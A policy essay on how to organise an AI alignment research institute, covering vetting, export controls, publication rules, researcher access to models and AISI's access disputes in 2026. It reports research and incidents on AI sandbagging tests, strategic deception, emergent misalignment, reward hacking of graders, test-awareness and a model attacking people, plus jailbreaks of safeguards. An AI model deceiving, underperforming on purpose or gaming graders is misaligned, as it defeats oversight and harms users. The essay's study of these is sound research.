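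Security vetting would give the state a say in hiring. In Britain, officials check people's backgrounds before letting them work regularly with secret material, and normally expect at least five years' residence in the country, or ten for the highest level of vetting. An institute that wanted a mathematician from Toronto might have to wait years or keep her away from anything secret. A director could also lose a candidate without learning the full reason.

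Unlike vetting, a nationality rule restricts access by citizenship without assessing the individual. The American government imposed such a rule on two frontier models in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners. Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

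The order applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The administration issued the order because Amazon researchers reported that they had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. This makes the order look excessive, though Anthropic obviously wanted its product back on sale. On 26 June Lutnick exempted the foreign staff of Anthropic and of certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. The administration lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. That was 18 days after Anthropic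 had withdrawn the models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers could use Fable 5 again on 1 July.

Mayer Brown considers the order legally novel. The Commerce Department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology, and it had said in earlier opinions that using cloud software from abroad was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. A later order might therefore fail in court, but an institute would lose access while the judges considered it.

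At an institute in Britain or Germany, nearly everyone would be a foreign national under American law. Applied literally, the order would have barred the directors from using Fable 5 but allowed any American doctoral student working there to use it. An institute in the United States would have had to deny access to its foreign staff while its American staff kept it. On the broadest reading described by the law firm Mayer Brown, even foreign employees who only maintained the computer systems might have needed a licence. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

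The ban lasted eighteen days, which is not long in a research project, but on 12 June nobody knew how long it would last. A director who wants to study one model's behaviour for two years has to allow for losing access to it halfway through. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also covered cyber defenders in partner countries, so being an ally was no protection. The British defence think tank RUSI made the same point in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. In July a committee of MPs warned that British scientists could lose key technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

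The Max Planck Society also considers nationality. Under its rules for research open to misuse (Max Planck Society, 2017), scientists should choose reliable and responsible staff, and in individual cases it may be wise to avoid partners or staff from certain states. Its guidelines on international cooperation (Max Planck Society, 2024) collect the existing rules and add no new duties. A director can accept an exception that scientists make for one risky project, but a rule against all foreigners would end worldwide recruitment, which matters a great deal in a field with so few senior people.

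### What it may publish

Secrecy would weaken the outside reviews that a director-led institute depends on. The argument for secrecy is that some results help attackers more than anyone else. For example, it would be reckless to publish a piece of text that makes every leading model explain how to grow anthrax.

The Max Planck Society has dealt with this problem in other sciences since 2010. Its scientists should consider the possible consequences of publication before a risky project begins, especially if someone could easily turn the result into a weapon without further expertise. They may then delay the paper, leave out the parts most open to misuse, or share certain results only with certain people. They may withhold a result entirely only as a last resort in exceptional cases, and possibly just for a time. The Society considers research that is fully secret from the start and for an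 indefinite period incompatible with its identity.

In the anthrax example, the researcher would first tell the developers and give them time to fix their models. She could then publish an explanation of why the attack worked without printing the text. Computer security researchers do much the same with software faults, often with a 90-day deadline so that a company can't postpone publication forever. After its July incident, AISI likewise told GitHub, the website its agents had used, and helped remove what they had left there before publishing its account.

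A method for detecting deception is a harder case because, as Bengio warns, publishing a defence can help attackers get around it. The institute could publish evidence that the method works and give the details only to developers and other laboratories, but then most scientists could not repeat the experiment. According to the Max Planck rules, withholding research can also be dangerous: people can't protect themselves from a threat they don't know about, and antivirus programs exist partly because researchers published what they knew about viruses. The case for withholding a result is strong when it gives attackers something ready to use and gives defenders little, but few alignment papers do that.

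Who decides matters as much as the rule. At Max Planck, the scientists responsible for a project decide, and they can ask an ethics committee for advice. The Society's Scientific Council elects the committee's three permanent members from different sections for three-year terms. The head of the relevant section joins them for each case, and the committee can add up to two experts. A doctoral student with a good reason may also raise a concern, and the researchers have the right to a hearing. The committee then makes a recommendation, and no minister takes part in the process.

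Germany's main research funder (DFG) and its national academy (Leopoldina) based their national recommendations, *Wissenschaftsfreiheit und Wissenschaftsverantwortung*, on these rules, so an alignment institute could borrow a tested procedure. In its 2024 guidance, the Max Planck Society adds that safety should come before transparency when the two conflict, but it still expects scientists to document their methods and data.

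A minister worried about weapons might find this too weak, because the committee can't stop a director who disagrees with it. The state could keep an emergency power to block a specific passage for six months, and would need a new decision for each extension. A director whose work was delayed would lose some priority over rivals. An unlimited power to withhold would do much more harm, because few young researchers want to spend four years on work that may never appear under their names.

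### Whose problems would it work on?

Governments also want useful research from institutes they fund. The Alan Turing Institute turned further towards defence after a minister's letter, and AISI's name change followed a wider trend. RUSI argues that governments increasingly treat frontier AI as a security matter, which moves decisions about it out of open politics and into the hands of a small group. It observes that even independent testers have begun to work more closely with national security bodies.

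The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, has objected to AISI's closeness to defence. There is good reason to worry, even if everybody at AISI is honest. Armed forces want to know whether a model is reliable enough to use, so a laboratory that works for them may spend its time making systems acceptable rather than asking whether anyone should use them. Its results may be secret, which prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Good researchers who object to military work may also refuse to join.

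Alignment research is particularly easy to divert to military use. Armies, like everyone else, want AI systems that do what their operators intend, so a general could request an ordinary alignment project and use the result in a weapon. An open institute could not prevent that either, because the military could read its published results, but it could ensure that everyone else had them too.

The best reply to AI Now is that AISI needs classified information to study some risks, such as whether a model could help someone build a nuclear bomb. Anthropic has worked with the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons for the same reason. A state that refused all such work would still have an army, but its citizens would be less safe.

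This reply justifies a team of vetted testers, which AISI already has, but it doesn't justify making a whole alignment institute secret. Researchers can use harmless examples to study why training produces a deceptive model, and their explanation should also apply to dangerous examples. If it doesn't, the vetted testers are well placed to notice.

A director could take requests from the government and keep the right to refuse them. That right would mean little if the ministry making the requests also decided next year's budget, so requested work should have a separate budget and a ceiling. A ceiling of 10 per cent of staff time, for example, would limit requested work in a department of 30 to the equivalent of three people.

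### Three possible arrangements

To compare the ways of organising an institute through a single project, suppose a director suspects that a frontier model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous knowledge so that its developer will think it harmless. She wants to hire a specialist from India, run the model with some safeguards off, and publish what she finds.

#### An open institute with no secret work

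The director hires the specialist as soon as he has a visa. They start with an open-weight model, which they can alter, and train it to hide what it knows about something harmless, such as medieval history. They then look for signs inside the network that distinguish hiding an answer from not knowing it. If they find one, they repeat the test on a closed model with whatever access its developer allows. They publish after a short delay and give their method to AISI.

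AISI's vetted staff can now try the method on secret questions about weapons. They may tell the director only whether it worked, but not on which questions. She would find this frustrating, particularly if it failed, because she would have to guess why. But she has kept control of her staff, her topic and her paper.

The institute would still need a safety officer, careful limits on internet access, and perhaps a locked computer cluster at security level 3. It would have to turn down any developer that insisted on level 5 before lending its model weights. Ministers might lose interest in an institute that could never see their secrets, and its directors would have less influence on ministers than AISI's staff do.

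#### An open institute with a separate secure site

Here the director starts in the same way but can send part of the project to a second building, where vetted colleagues work with closed weights and secret questions. If the method fails there, they can study the failure in detail. The public paper includes a version of their result that officials have cleared.

The specialist from India can't enter the second building, so some of his colleagues learn more about his own method than he does. The director also needs clearance to supervise those colleagues. If officials refuse or later withdraw her clearance, they take away part of her department without formally removing her.

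For decades, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has kept classified research off its campus and run Lincoln Laboratory, a defence laboratory, at a separate site. The separation has let foreign students work freely on campus, but it did not prevent protests against weapons research during the Vietnam War. After those protests, MIT gave up another defence laboratory, which became the independent Draper Laboratory in 1973.

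The larger danger is that the secure site grows faster than the open one. Governments find money for defence more easily than for theory, and ambitious researchers may follow it. Separate budgets would help, as would a rule against basing promotions on work that outside scientists can't read. Giving the secure site its own head would also be wise, because a minister could then close it or take it over without affecting the rest of the institute.

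A secure building would not guarantee the institute access to the best models. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes Anthropic refusing access even to AISI, which already has vetted staff.

#### A federally funded research and development centre

The United States has a third kind of institution, the federally funded research and development centre. The government pays for the laboratory, but a university, non-profit organisation or company runs it under contract. Lincoln Laboratory is one, as are Los Alamos, where the first atomic bomb was designed, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs.

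Under American procurement rules, such a centre meets a long-term research need that the government can't meet as well in other ways. It can see sensitive government data and confidential company data that ordinary contractors can't. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use its position to compete with private firms. An agreement lasts up to five years, and the agency reviews the centre before renewing it. The staff work for the contractor that runs the centre, so civil service pay scales need not apply to them.

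This would suit parts of the director's project very well. A developer worried about its secrets might trust a centre that is legally barred from competing with it, and the government could give the centre its weapons questions. But the director would first have to persuade the sponsoring agency to include the project in its programme. If the work were secret, everyone on it would need clearance, which the specialist from India would be very unlikely to get. Officials would check the paper before it was published, and she could do little if they objected.

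Some centres have a small budget for research of their own choosing. At the Energy Department's laboratories, it is usually limited to around 6 per cent of the total. A Max Planck director, by contrast, can choose how to spend most of the money, and outside projects bring in more.

The contractor has some independence, but the agency can replace it. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 until 2006, when the government, after a series of security and management failures, gave the contract to a consortium that included the university. Because changing a contractor takes years and attracts attention, this arrangement protects a laboratory better than AISI's position does, but it doesn't give the scientists a veto.

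Some of these centres work openly. Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, works with scientists from many countries and publishes its results. An American alignment institute could use the same legal form without becoming a weapons laboratory, if its sponsor were a science agency that didn't want to run one. Britain and Germany don't have this legal form, and would have little reason to copy it for research that doesn't need to be secret.

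An open institute that passes its methods to vetted testers gives directors the most freedom and would be the quickest to set up. Its founders could add a secure site later if one-word answers from AISI were holding the research back, though they would have to consider this early. A locked room can go into an existing building, but a site meant to withstand a determined state has to be designed for that from the start and would take years to build.

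## What access do researchers need, and who grants it now?

A director who suspects that a frontier model deliberately fails tests of dangerous knowledge needs access to the model to check. Its developer might only let her type questions into it, or might also show her the computation inside the network and the records of its training. She can answer more questions with more access. The developer currently decides how much she gets, but in September 2026 it became clear that the American government can influence that decision too.

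### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, was the first full statement of why access matters. With black-box access, an outsider sends inputs to a model and sees its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal computations. "Outside-the-box" access covers information such as training data, code and the company's own test results. The paper is about auditors, who check a system and report on it, but alignment researchers need much the same access, usually for longer. Dividing access more finely shows which questions researchers can answer with each kind.

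Anyone can study a model's behaviour through the interface its developer sells to customers. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave models an arithmetic test and documents stating that a high score would lead the company to remove their arithmetic skills. Three models answered fewer questions correctly than they otherwise did. The director's suspicion is therefore reasonable, and she could run a similar test for little more than the price of using the model.

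A researcher who can only send prompts to a model will find only what she thinks to look for. If the model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a thousand random prompts have about a 10 per cent chance of catching it, and she would need about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. If it misbehaves only when it sees one particular phrase, she may never find it. Someone who can see inside the network can calculate which changes to a prompt make the bad behaviour more likely, and use that to search for prompts that trigger it.

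Safeguards are another obstacle. A commercial model usually refuses dangerous requests, and a separate filter may also block them, so asking it about anthrax mostly tests the safeguards rather than what the model knows. Outsiders used to get past the safeguards with a clever prompt, but that now takes much more work. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. This is good for the public, but it shuts out researchers who can't get a version without the safeguards. AISI can get one, as it did for its July 2026 hacking tests.

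Researchers who want to study what a model is doing, as well as what it writes, need access to its activations, the long lists of numbers its network produces while it works on an answer. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a simple statistical test on these numbers to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. When set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the test caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers in their test sets. They didn't need anyone's permission because they used an open-weight model.

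A disagreement between AISI and Anthropic shows why the same access to closed models would be useful. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they had noticed they were being tested. More tests of behaviour can't easily settle this, since a model that recognises tests may pass the new ones too. With access to the activations, a researcher could look for the pattern that represents being tested, suppress it and see whether the bad behaviour returns. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

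Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, and it lets researchers test how training causes misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. When asked a set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. OpenAI sold fine-tuning of GPT-4o to ordinary customers, so researchers outside the company could run the experiment.

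Fine-tuning may also be the director's best way to uncover a hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, many of them at AISI, describes a contest in which one team trained five models, some of which hid what they could do, and another team tried to identify those models. The second team could not do so reliably, because the models that hid their abilities imitated weaker ones well enough to defeat tests of behaviour. Deeper access helped but did not provide a dependable test. Tests of internal states were more promising but raised false alarms, and training on even a single correct answer brought out the hidden ability but sometimes improved the honest models too.

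Researchers who have a model's weights can alter the model directly. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random noise to models' weights in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, but a model that is hiding an ability can perform better, presumably because the noise disrupts the hiding before it damages the ability.

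A developer can allow most such experiments on its own machines without handing over the weights, an arrangement Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. This would spare an institute the cost of guarding the weights, but the developer could watch the experiments and end them at any time. If the institute had its own copy, it could repeat an experiment five years later, even after the developer had retired the model.

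Training records help explain where a behaviour came from. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Anthropic to exploit quirks in the automated graders that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model through an interface, failed.

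This is the most direct evidence that access matters, but it comes from one model and only one team without access. The other teams also had an easier task than they would in practice, because the training data included documents describing the quirks. A developer's real records would be far larger and wouldn't include such descriptions.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators need information about a model and enough time with it, as well as access. They may learn less from a week with the activations of an unfamiliar model than from a year of ordinary use.

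| Access | A question that needs it | Example | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Does the model misbehave when it has a reason to? | Meinke and colleagues | Bad publicity |
| Safeguards removed | What could the model do if it did not refuse? | AISI's hacking tests of July 2026 | Accidents and misuse |
| Internal states | Is the model being honest, and does it know that this is a test? | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Clues to how the model works |
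| Fine-tuning | Which changes in training make a model misaligned? | Betley and colleagues | A version that has lost its safeguards |
| Weights | What happens if someone alters the network itself? | Tice and colleagues | Theft of the whole model |
| Training records | What in the training caused the behaviour? | Marks and colleagues | Trade secrets, and evidence for lawsuits |

A tester who has to warn a minister about a new model can do much of the job with the first two kinds of access. An alignment researcher studying why a model deceives people will eventually need the other kinds, which are harder for a developer to grant.

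### What the developers share with AISI

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers made a voluntary commitment to submit new models to AISI before release. In May 2024, a committee of MPs raised concerns about reports that AISI had been unable to test some models (Computer Weekly). The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models (Wired-Gov).

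Cooperation improved later. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes AISI testing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta with many of the public restrictions removed. AISI has no power to approve or ban a model.

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI also let AISI and its American counterpart look for weaknesses in their safeguards. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that AISI described the developers as providing "deep system access". According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company provided internal documents, the scores its filters gave to messages, and versions of its system ranging from unprotected to fully protected. This is much more access than a customer gets, but it is suited to breaking safeguards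 rather than studying how a model learned to deceive. As far as is publicly known, no developer has given AISI the weights of a closed frontier model.

The agreement Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 comes closer to what a research institute would want. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, the company promises to share its proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI, and to do research and publish reports with it. One topic is how to monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The agreement makes AISI the company's research partner as well as its tester. That could give AISI's scientists a much better understanding of Google's models, but it could also make them more reluctant to embarrass Google. The announcement doesn't specify which data the company will share or who has final approval of joint papers.

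AISI and the developers have not published their testing agreements, and most of the other terms are apparently secret. Outsiders don't know how long AISI may use a model, whether it can keep using the model after release, or whether a developer can delay or veto a publication.

When AISI published its first test results in May 2024, it referred to the five models by colour instead of name. By 2026 it was naming the models it tested, even when the results were as embarrassing for the developer as those of the July tests. Anthropic either had no veto over publishing those results or chose not to use it. A director of the new institute would need to know which, because a developer with a veto could use it next time.

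A public institute could publish its access agreements with developers. A reasonable agreement would give the developer a fixed period, such as 60 days, to correct errors and fix dangerous faults, after which the institute could publish its paper without the company's approval. It would also guarantee access for the length of a research project. Some developers might refuse such terms, though in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to show four outside evaluators source code, training data and saved versions of its models from different stages of training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

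### September and October 2026

AISI had good reason to expect early access to Anthropic's next model. In April the company had let it test the first Claude Mythos, which became the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated corporate networks in full, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. But the British government was already nervous after the American export order in June. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

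On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners, all of them American organisations. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the American government to bring in more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. ITPro reported that the release was the first for which Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Anthropic did not explain that decision to AISI, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Some British officials suspected that the American government had asked for it, but nobody had confirmed this at that point.

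At almost the same time, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported that the Cabinet Office mentioned this testing when journalists asked about Mythos 5.1. On 9 September Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the missing model with Burnham in the House of Commons. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also help keep the country safe.

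AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave a fuller answer that month in a letter to the Commons committee chaired by Labour MP Liam Byrne. He wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He also cited the Astra tests and wrote that AISI's "trusted relationships" still let it test models that represented jumps in capability across the industry, according to Mint.

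The committee also had difficulty getting access to AISI. On 7 September Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and had only just received a reply, which proposed a date when MPs would be away. His letter does not mention Mythos 5.1, but it shows that Parliament can struggle to question an institute inside government.

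On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Burnham met Trump at the United Nations in New York the same day. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

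A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners. This is sensible, because a model that is unusually good at finding software faults might find them in American government systems, and the government would want to fix those before anyone abroad, even an ally, could use the model to find them.

The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". That seems inconsistent with AISI's early access to the first Mythos and to Astra, unless American agencies had finished with those models first. It also seems inconsistent with the agreement described in the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, under which the two countries' institutes were to test models jointly and share access to them.

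On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request that AI developers not share models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Narayan said in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. Argon is a Google model, and the request Politico had reported was to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example doesn't show that either company had resumed sharing. When Bloomberg pressed him, Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. He added that a country relying on other people's technology had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome was.

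The interruption lasted longer than the 17 days often cited, for instance by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. That figure is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and the White House must have made its request before Politico heard about it. The reversal was reported 40 days after Mythos 5.1 was released, and even that understates the loss, because AISI would normally have had the model before its release.

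It is also unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan did not name it, and neither AISI nor Anthropic appears to have confirmed it publicly. By late October AISI and Anthropic were discussing how models newer than Mythos 5 behaved, but this is at most weak evidence that AISI had received it. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any wider group of models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The only certain loss is therefore access to one model from one company, at a time when AISI could still test the best model from that company's main competitor.

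### Would an autonomous institute have done better?

AISI needed permission from both the company and the US government to test an American model. It had a long-standing arrangement with the company, but no equivalent protection if the government changed its position. The 2024 agreement between the UK and US institutes did not prevent such a change.

Diplomacy seems to have restored the access. The Telegraph reported that Narayan, who had recently gained a seat at the Cabinet table, lobbied for the reversal. He told The Tribune that the talks lasted several weeks and moved from the royal gathering in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. He had an interest in presenting the result as a British success, and American officials may just have finished their review. Still, the reversal followed sustained pressure from people the White House had reason to listen to.

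A British institute without ministers behind it would probably have done worse than AISI. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, so independence from Whitehall would not have helped. The institute's director could have complained to Anthropic, which might have sympathised but would hardly have defied the White House. The institute would also have had less to offer. AISI gives developers free testing by experts whose knowledge of weapons and cyber-attacks is hard for companies to get elsewhere. Alignment research, such as a theory of why models deceive people, is much less useful to a company that is about to launch a model.

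The country an institute was in mattered more for access than whether it answered to a minister. Both the June order and the September release excluded foreigners in general, including universities and companies. A director-led institute in the United States might have been among Anthropic's partners. These events offer little support for the argument that the White House would have worried less about a civilian institute than about a foreign government agency that recruits from the intelligence services.

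However, the same interruption would have done less harm to an alignment institute. AISI wants to find faults before a launch, so getting a model 40 days after its release largely defeats that purpose. Forty days are about 5 per cent of a two-year study, and the institute's director could have spent them on an older model. For a study of how training teaches a model to hide its abilities, Mythos 5 would probably have been almost as useful as Mythos 5.1.

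This is less reassuring if the behaviour she studies appears only in the most capable models. Waiting also works only if the developer eventually gives outsiders access, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners. An institute that relied on public releases would gradually fall behind if companies withheld more of their best models from the public.

A director would also have to worry about losing access because of something she had published. By early September AISI had published its account of Mythos 5 attacking real people, and Anthropic had left AISI out of testing for the first time. The American request is a much better explanation than retaliation, because Anthropic excluded every other foreign organisation too. But if a company did want to punish a critic, an outsider would see much the same thing, a model withheld without explanation. AISI can ask a minister to find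 out why it was excluded, while an autonomous institute could make the refusal public, which would work better if it had published its agreement with the company.

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models before release. The MPs had also heard that independent evaluators lacked guaranteed access, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. While access remains voluntary, an institute can partly protect itself by making agreements with several developers. AISI, for example, could still test Astra when Anthropic turned it away. But this helps only when companies act separately, and would have been little use later that month, when the White House made the same request to OpenAI and Anthropic.

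## Could it get access without relying on developers' goodwill?

An alignment institute has four ways to depend less on developers' goodwill, though each makes it dependent on somebody else. It could study models that anyone can download, use models trained with public money, get a legal right to examine closed models, or sign agreements that a developer can't cancel at will.

### Open-weight models

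A company that has published a model's weights can't take them back. An institute that downloads them has every kind of access, except that most companies don't publish the training data along with the weights. AISI's Model Transparency team does some of its work on models with published weights.

The best open-weight models are also weaker than the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many tests into one index. In May 2026 it estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January; its earlier estimate was three months. The difference in scores in the May estimate was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

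In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models of February. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched a model from November 2025, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it ran fewer such tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months.

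How far behind a four-month lag leaves a model depends on how fast models improve. If the length of task they can complete doubles every four months, which is roughly the recent rate, the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(L/4) times as long as a model L months behind. With a four-month lag, if the best closed model can finish a job that takes a skilled person 16 hours, the best open-weight model can finish one that takes eight. For hacking, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, so with a lag of four to seven months, closed models can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can.

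The calculation is rough, partly because of how people measure the lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts back from an open-weight model's release to the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had reached 60 by then, so a short lag can hide a large recent jump. AISI warns that its own figure does not predict whether open-weight models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, was significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models.

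The estimates also leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released. If a developer keeps its best model to itself for four months, the open-weight models are eight months behind it, or two doublings.

Researchers can study many alignment questions on models that are one or two doublings behind the most capable ones. A researcher who wants to know why rewarding a model for passing tests teaches it to cheat can study one that programs for eight hours instead of sixteen. She can also train an open-weight model to hide an ability and test ways of detecting it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues needed only an open-weight model for their test for deception.

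A researcher can't use an open-weight model to find out whether a particular closed model is safe, or to study the effects of a training method that a developer keeps secret. She also can't use it to study behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. For example, an agent might need to be very good at recognising tests before it behaves differently in them.

Researchers may also misjudge where an open-weight model's behaviour comes from. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation might help explain why Kimi K3 trails American models. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. A distilled model may copy its teacher's habits along with its knowledge. If it deceives people, a researcher who can't see the training data may not be able to tell whether the deception came from the teacher or from the model's own training.

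The supply of open-weight models depends on companies continuing to publish them. Many of the strongest in Epoch AI's data come from four Chinese companies (Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba), any of which could stop. Alibaba published the weights of a large Qwen3 model in July 2025, but two months later it offered the larger Qwen3-Max only through its own interface. Meta did the same with Muse Spark in April 2026, although its Llama models had once been the leading open-weight models. The Chinese government could also forbid the publication of a model it considered useful to foreign armies.

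If all of these companies stopped tomorrow, the institute would keep everything it had downloaded but fall another month behind every month. After a year it would be 16 months behind, which is four doublings, so closed models could complete tasks 16 times as long as the institute's models could.

### Models trained with public money

Public bodies could provide a steadier supply, and some already train language models. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, makes the OLMo models. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million, about half of it public money, to a programme that Ai2 leads. In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes the Intern models.

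By a common rule of thumb, training such a model takes six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Approximate operations | What outsiders get |
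|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | Weights, saved versions from training, code and the means to reconstruct the data |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | 32 billion | About 6 trillion tokens | 1 × 10²⁴ | Weights, saved versions, code and data |
| Intern-S1 (2025) | 241 billion, with 28 billion active at a time | 5 trillion tokens, on top of Alibaba's original training | 0.8 × 10²⁴, plus Alibaba's | Mainly the weights |

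By comparison, Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, though it labels both figures speculative. On those estimates, Apertus took about a tenth as much computing as GPT-5 and about an eightieth as much as Grok 4.

None of the three was near the frontier overall when it came out. Apertus performed roughly as well as Meta's Llama 3.1, which was already more than a year old. Ai2 described OLMo 3 as performing close to similarly sized models that Alibaba had released earlier that year. The Shanghai laboratory reported strong results for Intern-S1 on scientific tasks, but much of the model's general ability came from Alibaba.

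Computing power explains only part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than Apertus used, but it scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to GPT-5's 150. A public project might get much closer to the frontier with the computers it already has if it could recruit people who know how companies prepare their data and train a model after its first pass through the text. Those people are expensive to hire, and some of what they know may involve copying other companies' models.

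Apertus and OLMo appeal to alignment researchers mainly because researchers can study how the models were trained. Suppose a model starts to flatter its users, and the director wants to know why. The developers saved versions of the model throughout training. If there are 1,000 of them, she can test the middle one, then search the first half if it already flatters people and the second half if it doesn't. By repeating this, she can find the stretch of training in which the behaviour appeared in about ten tests (2¹⁰ is 1,024). She can then read the text the model learned from during that stretch, remove whatever looks suspicious, and retrain the model from the version saved just before it. If the retrained model doesn't flatter people, she has found a cause.

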